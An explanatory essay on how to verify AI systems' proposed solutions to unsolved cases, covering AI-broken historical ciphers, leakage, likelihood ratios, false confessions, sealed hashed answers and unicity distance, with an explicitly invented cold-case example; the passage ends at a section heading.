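# How to Check an AI's Answer to an Unsolved Case

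## Unsolved cases and why a right answer is hard to recognise

An unsolved case is a question about something that happened, or something that somebody wrote, that has no known correct answer. Examples include cold murder cases, undeciphered letters, photographs of unidentified places, and intelligence questions about what a foreign government is doing. Without a known correct answer, called ground truth, an examiner has nothing to score a proposed answer against. Detectives, scholars and hobbyists have always proposed answers anyway. AI systems now propose them faster and in greater numbers, and someone has to decide which of their answers to believe.

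The best-documented examples are old ciphers. In September 2026 Carter Church, an engineer at the security firm SentinelOne, gave OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra a single scan of a coded letter from 1809 to Marmont, one of Napoleon's generals. The model broke the cipher in about six hours, and Church published a full reading in *Breaking the Marmont Cipher, 1809* (2026). The same month a Turkish security researcher, Eren Bozbulut, used Astra and other models to read five messages that the German agent Walter Koehler had sent in February 1944, according to Netzwoche's *Von Nazi-Spionen bis zum Zodiac-Killer* (2026). A Russian engineer then read a coded note from a bottle buried near Kaliningrad, and the blogger prinz, in *GPT-6 Astra Solves a WWI German Radio Cipher* (2026), reported success with German radio messages from the First World War. Satoshi Tomokiyo, a Japanese patent engineer who keeps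 an online list of unsolved ciphers, said in The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’* (2026) that people using AI had cracked most of the list since mid-September. As recently as June, the conference study *Solving Historical Ciphers with AI* had dealt with encrypted postcards, which typically use simple substitution ciphers.

### Why mathematics is easier to check

Mathematicians can accept a result even if none of them has followed the proof line by line. They can write the theorem and its proof in Lean, a formal language with a proof checker. A small program at the core of Lean accepts the proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The check is the same whether a professor or an AI system wrote the proof, and regardless of how many attempts failed before it. A person still has to make sure that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem, but the statement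 is usually far shorter than the proof.

Nothing comparable exists for a forty-year-old murder. The answer depends on events, the records of those events are incomplete and partly wrong, and no chain of formal steps leads from a case file to a name. In *AI labs need to start funding historical research*, the historian Benjamin Breen (2026) argues that the most important test of whether a historical problem suits AI is whether anyone could clearly prove or disprove a proposed solution. Breen suspects that this is a key part of why AI models have advanced so much further in mathematics than in the humanities. Codebreaking comes first on Breen's list of problems that qualify. Because ciphers are unusually easy to check, the 2026 decipherments are a poor guide to how far to trust an AI system that names a murderer.

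### Three situations

How far anyone can check an answer depends mostly on what evidence survives. Some answers can be checked by applying them, and the standard example is the key to a long cipher. The solver proposes a key, the rule that turns the coded text back into language, and anybody can apply it to the whole text and see whether the result is readable.

MVUEH is an 82-letter German Army message from July 1941, enciphered on the Enigma machine. Every attempt to break it since 2005 had failed. The web page *MVUEH*, which documents the solution, puts the number of possible daily machine settings at about 159 quintillion. GPT-6 Astra guessed that the message contained a place name sent twice, ROSENOWROSENOW, and looked for settings that would produce those fourteen letters. The other 68 letters were then used to test the settings it found. They decrypted to a request in German for a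 route of march and an immediate reply by radio. The settings also decrypted the message's header to the wheel position at which the text begins. Weierud (2026), a cryptology researcher whose website publishes the message, reports in *The MVUEH Break* seeing immediately that the key and the text were correct.

The letter to Marmont is a looser example. The News International's *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* (2026) reports that the letter has 24 lines, with about 1,300 hand-drawn marks and 155 different signs, and that several signs can stand for the same common letter. The model matched the letter to a partial key of 33 values that a historian had already catalogued, and worked out the rest. Each sign occurs about eight times on average, so a value that suits one word has to suit several others. Five signs occur only once, so their values remain ambiguous.

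In Live Science's *'A kind of Rosetta Stone'*, Church called the solution "mechanically testable" and said there was essentially no chance that a wrong key would produce coherent and historically consistent text. Anyone can test the coherence by running Church's published script. Checking the historical consistency takes more judgement. Church moved the letter's date to March 1809, shortly before Austria invaded Bavaria, and compared its contents with the war that followed.

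In other cases, a decisive test exists but nobody has run it. Suppose an AI system reads the file of an old murder and names a man. A swab from the scene has sat in a police store for thirty years, and a laboratory could compare his DNA with it. The system's reasoning may be excellent, but there is little point in arguing over it while the swab is still untested. It is more useful to ask who has custody of the sample, who will pay for the analysis, and whether enough material remains.

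Some cases have no decisive test. In some criminal cases, the suspect has died, the police have lost or destroyed the exhibits, and any new answer has to rest on documents that investigators have already read many times. A very short cipher can be just as hard to settle. This is the problem with claims to have read a name in Z13, a thirteen-character cipher from the unidentified Zodiac killer. A claim that a text contains no hidden message can also be hard to settle. Breen asked GPT-6 Astra about *Liber Loagaeth*, a book in a supposed angelic language that the Elizabethan occultist John Dee took down from the medium Edward Kelley. The model concluded that the book is not in code and consists almost entirely of nonsense syllables. It supported this by comparing counts of repeated characters in the book and in Dee's diary, and Breen thinks the conclusion makes sense. But the conclusion gives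 sceptics no key to test, and a convincing reading of the book would overturn it.

A case can move from one situation to another, for example when a new laboratory method makes a previously useless exhibit decisive, or when a flood in an evidence store ruins a decisive one.

### Leads and confirmations

An untested answer is at most a lead, which is a proposed answer good enough to justify more investigation but not to treat as established. A lead becomes firmer through confirmation, which is support from evidence that played no part in producing the answer and would probably have been different if the answer were wrong.

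The five Koehler cryptograms are an example. Bozbulut found a message in the US Coast Guard archives that resembled one of them. Netzwoche reports that Bozbulut and the models compared the two texts and worked out that the key came from passages in an 1893 Dutch prayer book. They could then decrypt all five messages. If the prayer book had been a wrong guess, the other four should have stayed unreadable.

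A story can be coherent without passing any test of this kind. On 20 February 1808 the American diplomat John Armstrong wrote from Paris to James Madison, then Secretary of State, in a numerical code. AFIO's *We have a winner in the Armstrong Madison encrypted letter contest* (2025), a notice from an association of former intelligence officers, presented a solution by one of the association's members, in which four sentences complain about French treatment of American shipping. The notice describes five layers of verification, which cover the text's grammar and coherence, its likeness to Armstrong's known letters, the frequency of common words, the natural flow of the language, and the unimportance of the codes left undeciphered.

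A solver who chooses the words will choose grammatical ones that sound like Armstrong, so a wrong solution could have passed nearly all of these checks. The solver had a lot of freedom, since the published code table has more than fifty entries for a text of sixty words and gives three different numbers for "have", a word that the text contains twice. Five months later, in Cryptiana's *Decoding Armstrong's Letter* (2025), Tomokiyo described the letter as still unsolved and passed on a request for help from the editor of Madison's papers. The notice does not mention AI, but language models easily write fluent prose in a period style, and checks of this sort would catch very few of their mistakes. AI solutions have already been disputed. Jaff (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.1 Solves the Cyphral Distich*, announced the reading of a 64-number cryptogram from the seventeenth century, and readers commenting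 on Schneier on Security's *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher* (2026) soon questioned it.

It can also be hard to tell which evidence an AI solver did not use to produce its answer. Weierud found that Astra's logs contained correct reference numbers for files in the German federal archives. The numbers do not appear on Weierud's website, and Weierud could not tell whether the model had accessed the archive's digitised collections or found the files elsewhere. This hardly matters for an Enigma key, which either works or fails, but it could matter a great deal in a murder inquiry. An answer that agrees with a witness statement gains very little support from it if the AI may already have read the statement.

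### How much a good fit is worth

Probability theory gives a way to say how far a piece of evidence should move an investigator. It is easiest to state in odds, the probability that an answer is right divided by the probability that it is wrong:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are how probable the answer was, relative to its rivals, before anyone considered the evidence. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the answer is right than if it is wrong. The posterior odds are the odds the investigator should give the answer after considering the evidence.

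Suppose that one of a million people committed a murder and nothing distinguishes them, so the prior odds against any particular person are 1 to 999,999. An AI system then assembles circumstantial evidence that one man owned the right kind of car, lived near the scene, and left town the week after. If this combination is 1,000 times more likely if he is guilty than if he is innocent, multiplying the prior odds by 1,000 gives posterior odds of 1,000 to 999,999. The probability that he did it is about 0.1%.

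Many people find this result hard to accept, but it helps to count the people who fit the description. If the real murderer is certain to fit it and one innocent person in a thousand also does, then about 1,000 innocent people in the pool fit, and the man is one of about 1,001 candidates. People often hear that the match is a thousand times likelier if he is guilty and conclude that the odds of his guilt are a thousand to one, a mistake lawyers call the prosecutor's fallacy.

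This evidence is still valuable to detectives because it has made one man a thousand times more likely to be guilty. He is a good lead, although he is almost certainly innocent. To reach a 99% probability of guilt, the investigators would need further evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 100,000, independent of what they already have. If he left town because he had sold the car, the two facts overlap, and the investigators can't simply multiply their likelihood ratios.

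The size of the pool matters in another way when an AI system does the searching. If a detective investigates fifty innocent people, and one innocent person in a thousand fits the circumstantial evidence, there is about a 5% chance that at least one of the fifty fits. An AI system that searches a million innocent people would find about a thousand who fit, on average. About one of them would fit by a one-in-a-million coincidence, with details far more striking than anything the detective would have found. If a report presents only this best match and omits how many people were searched, readers can't see that chance alone produced it.

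A solver searches through ways of reading the evidence as well as through people. The solver decides which dates to count, which spellings of a name to allow and which witness to discard as unreliable. These are free choices, meaning that the solver could have made them differently, and each one raises the chance of a false fit. If an AI system tries a hundred independent ways of reading the evidence against one innocent man, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of fitting, the chance that at least one fits him is nearly one in ten. A person would tire long before trying a hundred readings. Church told AFP that AI mostly brings persistence, according to The Straits Times. With a weak test, persistence produces false answers along with true ones.

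Searching through many possible answers does no harm if the test is strict enough. About two or three wrong Enigma settings out of 159 quintillion should produce a given fourteen-letter phrase at a given place by chance, but none of them should also turn the remaining 68 letters into German. Cases that rest on circumstantial evidence rarely allow such a strict test.

### Judging work that people cannot check unaided

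Scalable oversight refers to methods that let people judge AI work they could not judge unaided, such as having two AI systems debate in front of a human judge. People need these methods more as AI systems take on tasks that are too long, technical or fast for a person to follow.

Unsolved cases are hard because researchers have no known answer to compare with the judge's. They normally test a method for checking an AI's answers on questions whose answers they know and the judge does not, then count how often the judge ends up right. Later events may not expose a mistake in an unsolved case either, as they do when faulty software crashes or a bad forecast fails to come true. If a murderer is dead, for example, a judge who accepts the wrong name may never find out.

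The checker may also have far less time than the task requires. Weierud estimated that Astra's two days of work on the Enigma message would have taken a human researcher weeks or even months. After confirming the key, Weierud was still going through the logs, but could accept the answer before understanding how the model had reached it because the key could be tested on the message. In a cold case with no surviving exhibits, a checker would have to judge the reasoning.

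## Writing down the claim and what would prove it wrong

Much of the work of checking an AI's answer comes before anyone looks at new evidence. The checkers state the claim and split it into parts, save the record of the AI's run, list the free choices, trace the cited facts, look for leaks, and write down what the claim predicts. They have to write the predictions before running the tests, because people who know a result easily persuade themselves that they expected it.

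Here is an invented example. On the evening of Friday 14 November 1986, somebody killed a pharmacist, Margaret Hale, in the storeroom of her shop. The locked door was undamaged, and detectives never charged anyone. Forty years later, a police team gives an AI system the scanned case file and asks who did it. The system replies with an eleven-page argument that the killer was probably Peter Lorne, a locksmith who had worked on the shop.

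### Splitting the claim

Nobody can test eleven pages of argument at once. The team reduces them to one sentence: Peter Lorne killed Margaret Hale in her storeroom on the evening of 14 November 1986. It then splits the sentence into parts that can fail separately:

- The "P. Lorne" on an invoice for the shop's lock is the same man as the "Pete" whom a witness saw arguing with Hale.
- He was in the town that evening.
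- He could get into the shop without breaking in.
- He killed her.

If each of the four parts has a 90% chance of being true, assuming the parts before it are true, the whole claim has only about a 66% chance (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Splitting the claim also shows which parts the evidence supports. The first three parts are the easiest to verify, but verifying all three would show only that Lorne could have done it.

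Claims about ciphers split in the same way. On *MVUEH*, the web page about the Enigma message of July 1941, the machine settings count as verified. The reading of the signature, Waschbusch, is tentative, and the restored spelling and punctuation are editorial. If a historian found that someone else had signed the message, the settings would still be right.

### Saving the record and listing the choices

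The team saves the prompts, the searches, the files the system opened and the candidates it dropped. Jaff published some of this for the Cyphral Distich, a seventeenth-century cryptogram of 64 numbers. Claude Fable 5.1 needed 44 minutes and 176,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Jaff did not interject, so readers know that nobody steered the model towards an answer along the way. Jaff also mentions that the model tried a few approaches before the one that worked. Checkers need the details of such failures to see how much the model searched before it found the answer.

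In the Hale case, the saved prompt ends with "take another look at the tradesmen". The log lists twelve candidates, and the system skipped 300 handwritten pages that it could not read.

The team can also use the log to list the free choices. The system dropped a neighbour as a candidate because his wife gave him an alibi, but it disregarded the alibi Lorne's wife gave for Lorne. It took a witness's "about seven" to mean any time between half past six and half past seven. It believed a witness who saw a white van near the shop and ignored another who saw a blue car. Any of these choices might be reasonable, but they all favour Lorne as the answer, and someone who read only the eleven pages would not notice that the system had made them.

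A method that gives the solver enough free choices could produce almost any message. Kryptos, a copper sculpture that the artist Jim Sanborn installed at the CIA's headquarters in 1990, carries four encrypted passages. Codebreakers solved three of them in the 1990s, but not the fourth, K4. In *Kryptos K4 Plaintext*, Belanger (2025) claimed to have solved it with a long series of operations. One shifts every letter by between one and six places, alternating in direction. Another applies 27 running keys at once, which are passages of text used letter by letter as the key. Belanger took these from two Wordsworth poems, choosing them because they contain the words "vows", "tear" or "love". Finally, the solver picks the message out of a grid, guided by more running keys.

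Ten choices with three options each would give 59,049 different procedures, and Belanger made far more than ten choices. If the choices are listed, a checker can estimate how many rival answers they would have allowed.

### Tracing each fact to its source

Language models sometimes invent references, so the team has to open every document the system cites and find the passage. The team then traces each fact back to whoever first recorded it. The eleven pages on Lorne mention three reports of a white van: a witness statement, a detective's summary and a newspaper article. The detective and the newspaper both got their information about the van from that witness, so the three reports have a single source.

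Reputable sources make mistakes too. K4 has 97 letters, as Scientific American's *A Solution to the CIA’s Kryptos Code Is Found after 35 Years* reports. The magazine's later article, *Final Clues to Mystery of CIA Kryptos Puzzle Released*, gives the length as 79, which is also Sanborn's age in the same sentence. Anyone can check the length by counting the letters on the sculpture, but an AI system that had read only the later article would start with the wrong number.

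Quotations also change as people copy them. RR Auction's *Kryptos K4* (2025) quotes Elonka Dunin, a leading Kryptos researcher, as telling Scientific American that if the finders of a text lack the method, "it's not solved". Those words are not in the magazine's report on the find, which quotes her as saying that people who claim a solution and can't show the method "get booed out of the room". The meaning is close, but a checker should use the magazine's wording, because RR Auction was about to sell the solution and had an interest in K4 counting as unsolved.

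### Looking for leaks

Leakage means that all or part of the answer reached the AI system through its training data, prompt or web searches. It is a familiar problem in tests that score models on questions with known answers, but it can also mislead people about a single case. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Thomas Bloom, who maintains the website that lists these problems, replied that GPT-5 had only found published solutions that he had not known about.

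In an unsolved murder, the leak is usually somebody's theory. The team searches the Hale file for Lorne's name and finds a 1991 memo in which a detective, now retired, argues that Lorne did it. The AI system may have repeated the memo, with some help from the hint about tradesmen, so its agreement with the detective may not be independent. The team removes the memo and the hint and starts a fresh run. This time the system rates Lorne and the neighbour about equally likely to be the killer, so Lorne is still a lead, but a weaker one than he seemed.

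### What false confessions show about leaks

Police have faced this problem for much longer, because a suspect can also repeat what somebody has told him. Detectives keep a few details of a crime out of their media releases, such as the tool the culprit used or the way he got in. LibreTexts' *Examining False Confessions*, a chapter of an online textbook, calls these details "hold back evidence". If a suspect describes them without prompting, he was probably at the scene. The test fails if somebody has told him the details, even by accident. More generally, held-back evidence is any set of facts that people keep from a solver so they can check the answer against it.

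In *The Substance of False Confessions* (2010), the law professor Brandon Garrett examined how this test had worked on innocent people. By then, DNA testing had cleared 250 convicted people in the United States, 40 of whom had confessed. Garrett obtained trial or pretrial records for 38 of them. According to the police, 36 of the 38 had given specific and accurate details of the crime. In 27 of the cases, officers testified that they had not disclosed the facts to the suspect. In *Contaminated Confessions Revisited* (2015), Garrett added 26 more recent cases. In the combined group, 62 of 66 false confessions (94%) contained information that the innocent suspects could not have known for themselves.

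The share with inside information is probably lower among false confessions in general, because courts had convicted all 66 of these people and a vague confession is less likely to persuade a jury. Garrett notes that the cases also can't be used to estimate how often people confess falsely. But they do show that accurate inside details are weak evidence when nobody can establish where the suspect got them.

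The records rarely show exactly how the details got in, but Garrett found some clear examples. In Chicago, Marcellius Bradford kept saying that another youth had hit the victim with a brick, but the police had found a bloodstained piece of concrete. An assistant state's attorney asked, "Was this brick a piece of concrete from the ground?", and Bradford agreed. Every "brick" in the typed statement was then changed to "concrete", with Bradford's initials beside the corrections. In Nebraska, police showed Ada JoAnn Taylor a video of the crime scene and gave her the other defendants' statements to read. When a lawyer asked her what she remembered without such help, she could not name anything offhand.

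Officers can also do this without noticing. James Trainum, a detective, described showing a suspect the evidence to impress on her how strong the case was. She repeated it in her confession, and the detectives realized what they had done only because they had videotaped the interrogation. Only one of Garrett's 66 cases seems to have had a complete recording. The suspect in that case, Johnny Williams, could tell the police nothing about the crime beyond "I guess I did it".

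An AI system that has read the whole case file is in much the same position as Taylor. Its account of the murder will contain the held-back details because the file contains them, so the team can't count the agreement as support. Follow-up prompts can cause the same problem. If a detective asks whether the weapon might have been something heavier, the system may change its answer, as Bradford did, and the final version will look as if it had been right from the start. This is another reason to keep every prompt.

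Detectives can't make a suspect forget what they have told him, but a team checking an AI system can remove pages from the file and start a new run. That won't help if the model learned the details in training, for example from newspaper reports or a podcast about the case.

The team also has to hold back different facts than a detective would, choosing ones that differ from one suspect to another. A detective asks about the weapon to find out whether the suspect was there. The AI system was not there, so a correct guess about the weapon would be poor evidence that it has named the right man. In the Hale case, the team has kept one such suspect-specific fact out of the scans, an unidentified fingerprint in Hale's blood on the inside of the storeroom door.

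Checkers should list everything in the file that an AI system's answer fails to explain next to what it explains, and they should not excuse the mismatches. In 50 of the 66 cases, the confession also contained details that did not fit the crime. Prosecutors could excuse these by arguing that the suspect was lying about them and had revealed his guilt through the rest.

### When somebody already has the answer

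For a few puzzles, a person who knows the answer can say whether a solution is right. Sanborn could do this for K4, and in September 2025 the writers Jarett Kobek and Richard Byrne emailed him the full text. They had found it without breaking the cipher. According to Scientific American, Byrne had photographed Sanborn's papers in the Smithsonian's archives, and Kobek noticed that some taped-together scraps contained the text. Sanborn had made them in 1990, according to RR Auction, to show CIA officials that the sculpture's message was not offensive. He had cut the sentences into strips and taped them together out of order so that the officials would not easily remember them. He later gave the scraps to the archive by mistake.

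Sanborn confirmed that the text was genuine, and the Smithsonian sealed the files for fifty years at his request. "There's no way on earth that this is a cryptographic solve," Kobek said. The two men had the right words but did not know how to derive them from the carved letters. If an AI system produced the right text, Sanborn's confirmation would establish only that the words were right. To show that it had broken the cipher, the system would have to give a method that turns the 97 letters into the text, and a record showing that it had not found the text first and then fitted a method to it.

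Sanborn sold the solution at auction in November 2025 to Paradigm, an investment firm, which paid nearly a million dollars according to Il Post's *Ora è una società di criptovalute a custodire la soluzione* (2026). Paradigm wanted to check other people's solutions without learning the answer itself, so it used a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short string of characters. The same text always gives the same string, changing one letter gives a completely different string, and nobody has a practical way to recover the text from the string.

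In the simplest version of this check, the person with the answer publishes its hash. Anyone with a proposed solution can hash it and compare the two hashes. This works for a long text but not for a short answer such as a name. If the answer is one of a million names, a laptop can hash them all in about a second and find the match. To prevent this, the person with the answer can add a long random string to it before hashing, and reveal both later.

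Paradigm used a more elaborate version (Paradigm, 2026). Sanborn typed the text into a new computer, which hashed it and sent the hash to a Google cloud service. The service combined the hash with a secret key to make a verification tag, and Paradigm then wiped the computer. When somebody submits a solution, the system puts it through the same process and compares the tags. Without the key, solvers can't test guesses on their own machines. They have to use Paradigm's website, where each attempt costs a dollar, so trying a billion texts would cost a billion dollars. In June 2026 Paradigm reported a surge in AI-assisted attempts, none of them successful.

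Because a sealed answer of this kind is hashed, a solution that is nearly right gets no credit. Il Post notes that Sanborn put deliberate errors into the sculpture's text, and a solver who silently corrected one might fail the test even if everything else was right. The system also compares solutions with what Sanborn typed, so everyone has to trust that he typed it correctly.

### Predictions before evidence

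Nobody has a sealed answer to the Hale murder, but the team can seal its own predictions before it runs any tests. It can add a random string to the dated document, publish a hash of it, and reveal the document after the tests to prove that nobody changed it. This way, the team does not have to accuse Lorne in public in the meantime. The team should also state how many predictions it has sealed. Otherwise it could seal one for each of twelve suspects and reveal only the one that came true.

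The strongest predictions concern facts that nobody in the investigation knows yet. A standard police manual by Fred Inbau and John Reid calls confirmation of such facts "independent corroboration", and the usual example is a suspect who tells the police where he hid the weapon. But even this kind of evidence can mislead. Jeffrey Deskovic, a teenager in New York State, reportedly told police that he had hit a classmate with a Gatorade bottle. Officers testified that they searched the scene the next day and found a Gatorade bottle cap. DNA later showed that another man had murdered the classmate. The police may already have known about the bottle, or the cap may have been litter.

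The team also has to write down what would refute the claim, because people are good at explaining away evidence against a theory they believe. Courts convicted 19 of Garrett's 66 confessors even though DNA tests had already excluded them. In several of these cases, prosecutors suggested that the DNA came from a consensual partner of the victim, but they never identified the partner. After a test excluded Jamie Lee Peterson in Michigan, his confession changed to include a second attacker. Such explanations can be true, but if investigators may add one after every unfavorable result, no result can count against their theory.

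For the claim about Lorne, the team writes:

| Part of the claim | Prediction | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| "P. Lorne" and "Pete" are the same man | The 1986 trade directory lists no other locksmith called Peter in the town | The witness's "Pete" turns out to be somebody else |
| He was in the town | His firm's job book has no distant job that evening | A customer's signature for a job too far away |
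| He could get in without force | Lorne cut the keys for the shop's lock, or Hale knew him well enough to let him in | Hale had changed the lock, and she never opened the door after closing time |
| He killed her | The fingerprint in her blood is his | The fingerprint belongs to somebody else |

The predictions differ in what they can show. A distant job in the job book would clear the locksmith, but the lack of one would hardly count against him, because an innocent locksmith would probably have been in his own town on a Friday evening too. The fingerprint could be strong evidence for or against his guilt, provided that the team decides now whether it would accept a story about a second person in the storeroom. The team decides that it would not, since nothing in the file suggests a second person was there.

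The team starts with the job book because it is the easiest to check. Lorne's former employer still has it. It shows that on 14 November 1986 Lorne replaced a lock ninety miles away, and that the customer signed for the work at ten past seven, about the time of the murder. One detective suggests that Lorne forged the signature. That is a new claim with no evidence, and the team would have to write it down and split it into parts like the first one. The team's time is now better spent comparing the neighbour's fingerprints with the one on the storeroom door.

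## Counting how many other answers fit: the test for ciphers

A checker can often work out how many other answers would fit a cipher, whereas nobody can say how many other people in the town would have fitted the Hale file as well as Peter Lorne did. The other answers to a cipher come from other keys, which anyone who knows how the system works can count. A readable solution is almost certainly right if hardly any wrong key would turn the text into language, but it proves very little if thousands would.

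### How long a message has to be

In 1949, the American mathematician Claude Shannon showed how to make the calculation, and *A Brief Guide to the Authentication of Cryptanalytic Claims* (Shapiro, 2026) explains it for people who study historical ciphers.

Each letter in a message could be any of 26, so specifying one takes log₂ 26, or about 4.7 bits, where a bit is one choice between two equally likely options. A string of n letters can therefore take 2^(4.7n) forms, nearly all of them gibberish. English is far more predictable than random letters. Shannon had people guess texts letter by letter and estimated from their success that each letter carries only 0.6 to 1.3 bits of information. Shapiro uses 1.17 bits. The remaining 3.53 bits per letter are redundancy, so a random string of n letters has about one chance in 2^(3.53n) of being sensible English.

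The other half of the calculation is the number of keys. In a simple substitution cipher, each letter of the alphabet always has the same replacement. There are 26 × 25 × 24 × … × 1 ways to choose the replacements, which is about 2^88.4, so the key contains 88.4 bits. A wrong key turns the coded text into something close to random letters. Multiplying the number of keys by the chance that random letters make sense gives

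expected false solutions = 2^(H(K) − R × n)

where H(K) is the number of bits in the key, R is the redundancy per letter and n is the length of the message. For a short message the exponent is positive and false solutions are plentiful. It falls to zero, which means one false solution on average, when the length is

U = H(K) / R = 88.4 / 3.53 ≈ 25 letters

U is the unicity distance, the length of encrypted text beyond which a checker no longer expects a false but readable solution by chance. Each further letter divides the expected number of such solutions by about 11.5.

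About one false solution would still fit a message of exactly 25 letters, so checkers need a margin. The cryptologist James Reeds added 20 bits, which raises the minimum to about 31 letters. He allowed for some texts being more predictable than others, and calculated 99.8% confidence that no false solution exists at that length. Shapiro suggests that cryptologists might prefer a 50% margin, which raises the minimum to about 38 letters, because estimates of redundancy are inexact.

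A much shorter text can be enough if the cipher has few possible keys. Around 1597 a reader of Spenser's *Faerie Queene* wrote a coded note of eight letters, YB YRFGRE, in the margin. Moving each letter twelve places along the 24-letter alphabet of the time gives LO LESTER, for Lord Leicester. A cipher of this type has only 24 keys. Shapiro assumed that as many as 10,000 different eight-letter texts would have made sense in that margin, and still put the chance of a false solution at about 1 in 458,000.

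Checkers should count only the keys that the sender might have used. For example, a cipher might shift the letters of a message by amounts that depend on a 16-letter key. If the sender chose the key at random, it contains 75.2 bits and the unicity distance is about 21 letters. If the key was a memorable phrase, such as "Napier was cunning", Shapiro estimates that it contains only 18.7 bits, which reduces the unicity distance to about five letters. A solver may therefore be tempted to assume a memorable key, which is legitimate if the solver has grounds for it besides the solution.

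Finding a solution usually takes more text than checking one. A solver who relies on common three-letter sequences uses only about 30% redundancy, so needs about 63 letters to break a simple substitution cipher. A lucky guess at a phrase in the message can reduce the amount of text needed, as ROSENOW did for the Enigma message.

### Which solutions people can confirm

The formula works only if someone can say what the keys are. *A Typology of Pseudo-Cryptology* (Láng, 2025) therefore sorts ciphers by how far anyone can confirm a solution, from easiest to hardest.

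| Type | How it works | What a checker can do |
|---|---|---|
| Simple and polyalphabetic substitution | One cipher alphabet, or several in a fixed order, replace the letters | Apply the key to another part of the text |
| Homophonic substitution | Common letters have several symbols each, and some symbols may stand for whole words | Confirm the letters if the text is long enough, and judge the words from context |
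| Transposition | The letters of the message change places | Confirm a rule that accounts for every letter, but not one that picks letters out of a long text |
| Book cipher | Numbers point to words or letters in an agreed book | Repeat the count in the right edition, if anyone can identify it |
| Artificial language | Symbols stand for words or ideas | Learn the proposed vocabulary and see whether it works elsewhere |

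The last type is difficult because a flexible enough dictionary will fit anything. Láng imagines a solver who reads a text as a string of nouns with no grammar. Somebody else could read the same symbols as a list of demons, and neither could refute the other. But evidence can still build up. Gábor Tokai and Levente Király read the Rohonc Codex, an illustrated manuscript in an unknown script, as religious text in an artificial language. In their dictionary, one combination of symbols can mean "we", "man" or "you", which should make a checker cautious. However, words they worked out in one part of the codex also make sense in others, and the numbers in its stories match the Gospels, including five loaves, two fish and twelve baskets. Láng regards this as real confirmation, although no formula can measure its strength.

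### A solution that experts accepted

The Zodiac killer murdered at least five people in northern California in 1968 and 1969 and sent four ciphers to newspapers. Amateurs soon broke the first, which has 408 characters, by guessing that it contained the word "kill". Nobody solved the second, Z340, until David Oranchak, Sam Blake and Jarl Van Eycke did in December 2020. In that one, the killer had replaced the letters and rearranged them.

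Z340 has 340 characters and 63 different symbols. If each symbol could stand for any of the 26 letters, the key would contain about 296 bits and the unicity distance would be 84 letters. The true figure is higher because the solution contains misspellings and bad grammar, and a checker who accepts those must also accept them in false solutions. The cryptographer Joachim von zur Gathen took these anomalies into account and still put the unicity distance at no more than 152, less than half the length of the message.

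According to Láng, cryptologists had rejected an earlier solution, by a well-known historian of cryptography, that covered only the first half. That half has about 170 characters, and most of the symbols appear in it too rarely to constrain the reading. The 2020 solution covered the whole text. Other people tested it and got similar results, the FBI confirmed it, and by the night after the announcement hardly anyone disputed it. Oranchak, posting on an online forum as doranchak (2020), explained that the FBI's codebreakers had not needed to do the mathematics from scratch because they had long experience with pen-and-paper ciphers and this one resembled others they had seen.

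### Thirteen symbols and a name

Experts disagree much more about the killer's third cipher, Z13. In April 1970 the *San Francisco Chronicle* received a letter that read "My name is", followed by thirteen symbols. In December 2025 the Daily Mail and the Los Angeles Times reported a solution by Alex Baber, an amateur investigator, who read the symbols as "Marvin Merrill". Baber says this was an alias of Marvin Margolis. Police had questioned Margolis after the murder of Elizabeth Short, the "Black Dahlia", in Los Angeles in 1947 (Goffard 2025, *An amateur codebreaker may have just solved the Black Dahlia and Zodiac killings*). If Baber is right, the same man killed Short and committed the Zodiac murders.

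Baber used AI to generate 71 million names and narrow them down. He says he eliminated 94% of them because they did not belong to real people, then cut the list to 184, 35, 14 and finally one.

The name does not fit the symbols in the order the killer wrote them. The first and twelfth symbols are both A, but the first letter of "Marvin Merrill" is M and the twelfth is L. Hodel (2026), who promotes a rival suspect, raises the problem of repeated symbols in *Z13 Reality Check*. Baber avoids this problem by rearranging the symbols first. In a grid of two rows and seven columns, he writes the first six symbols and a blank in the top row, and the other seven backwards in the bottom row. He then puts the columns in the order 3457216 and replaces each symbol with a letter. The top row then reads MARVIN and the bottom row MERRILL.

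The steps are easy to repeat and they do produce the name. But how many other names would they produce?

Z13 has thirteen symbols, but only eight different ones. If each stands for a different letter, there are 26 × 25 × … × 19, or about 63 billion, ways to replace them, which is 36 bits. Seven columns can be arranged in 5,040 ways, which adds 12 bits, for a total of 48. Thirteen letters of ordinary English have about 46 bits of redundancy. By Shannon's formula, about five wrong keys should turn Z13 into sensible English.

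Five false fits is far too low an estimate for names. At 1.17 bits per letter, only about 38,000 strings of thirteen letters would make sense, but Baber's search began with 71 million. Grammar and meaning limit which words can follow each other in a sentence, while almost any first name can precede almost any surname. If all 71 million are acceptable answers, the same arithmetic gives about 9,000 false fits. If only the 4 million or so names left after Baber's first cut are acceptable, it gives about 550. Very short texts also have less redundancy than the 75% used in the formula. Shapiro notes that English reaches that level only at about 20 letters.

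*My Name Is… Sarah The Horse?*, an article on Oranchak's website Zodiac Killer Ciphers, describes his search of a database of a hundred million names, with the parts in different orders and with initials allowed. Even with the symbols in their original order, 213 names fitted, including Chastity Tracy. About one in every two million attempts fitted. The rate for random letters would have been one in twelve million, but names fit more often because they repeat common letters such as A and E. A second search, for ordinary words, found many phrases, including the one in the article's title.

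Baber's grid makes far more names possible. In the video *Zodiac and Black Dahlia SOLVED! By Sherlock or Charlatan?*, Oranchak (2026) reports finding close to 80,000 names by following Baber's steps, including Joseph Johnson and Robert Bennett. Some of these names require two symbols to stand for the same letter, which happens in the killer's solved ciphers but not in Baber's key. The second layer of decipherment multiplies the number of possible keys by 5,040. This makes a coincidence more likely, contrary to Baber's argument that a suspect's name is more remarkable when it emerges after two layers than after one.

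All this assumes that the killer enciphered a real name. He had promised to reveal his identity once before, in a letter about the 408-character cipher. When codebreakers solved that cipher, they found a message in which he refused to give his name.

### The case for "Elizabeth"

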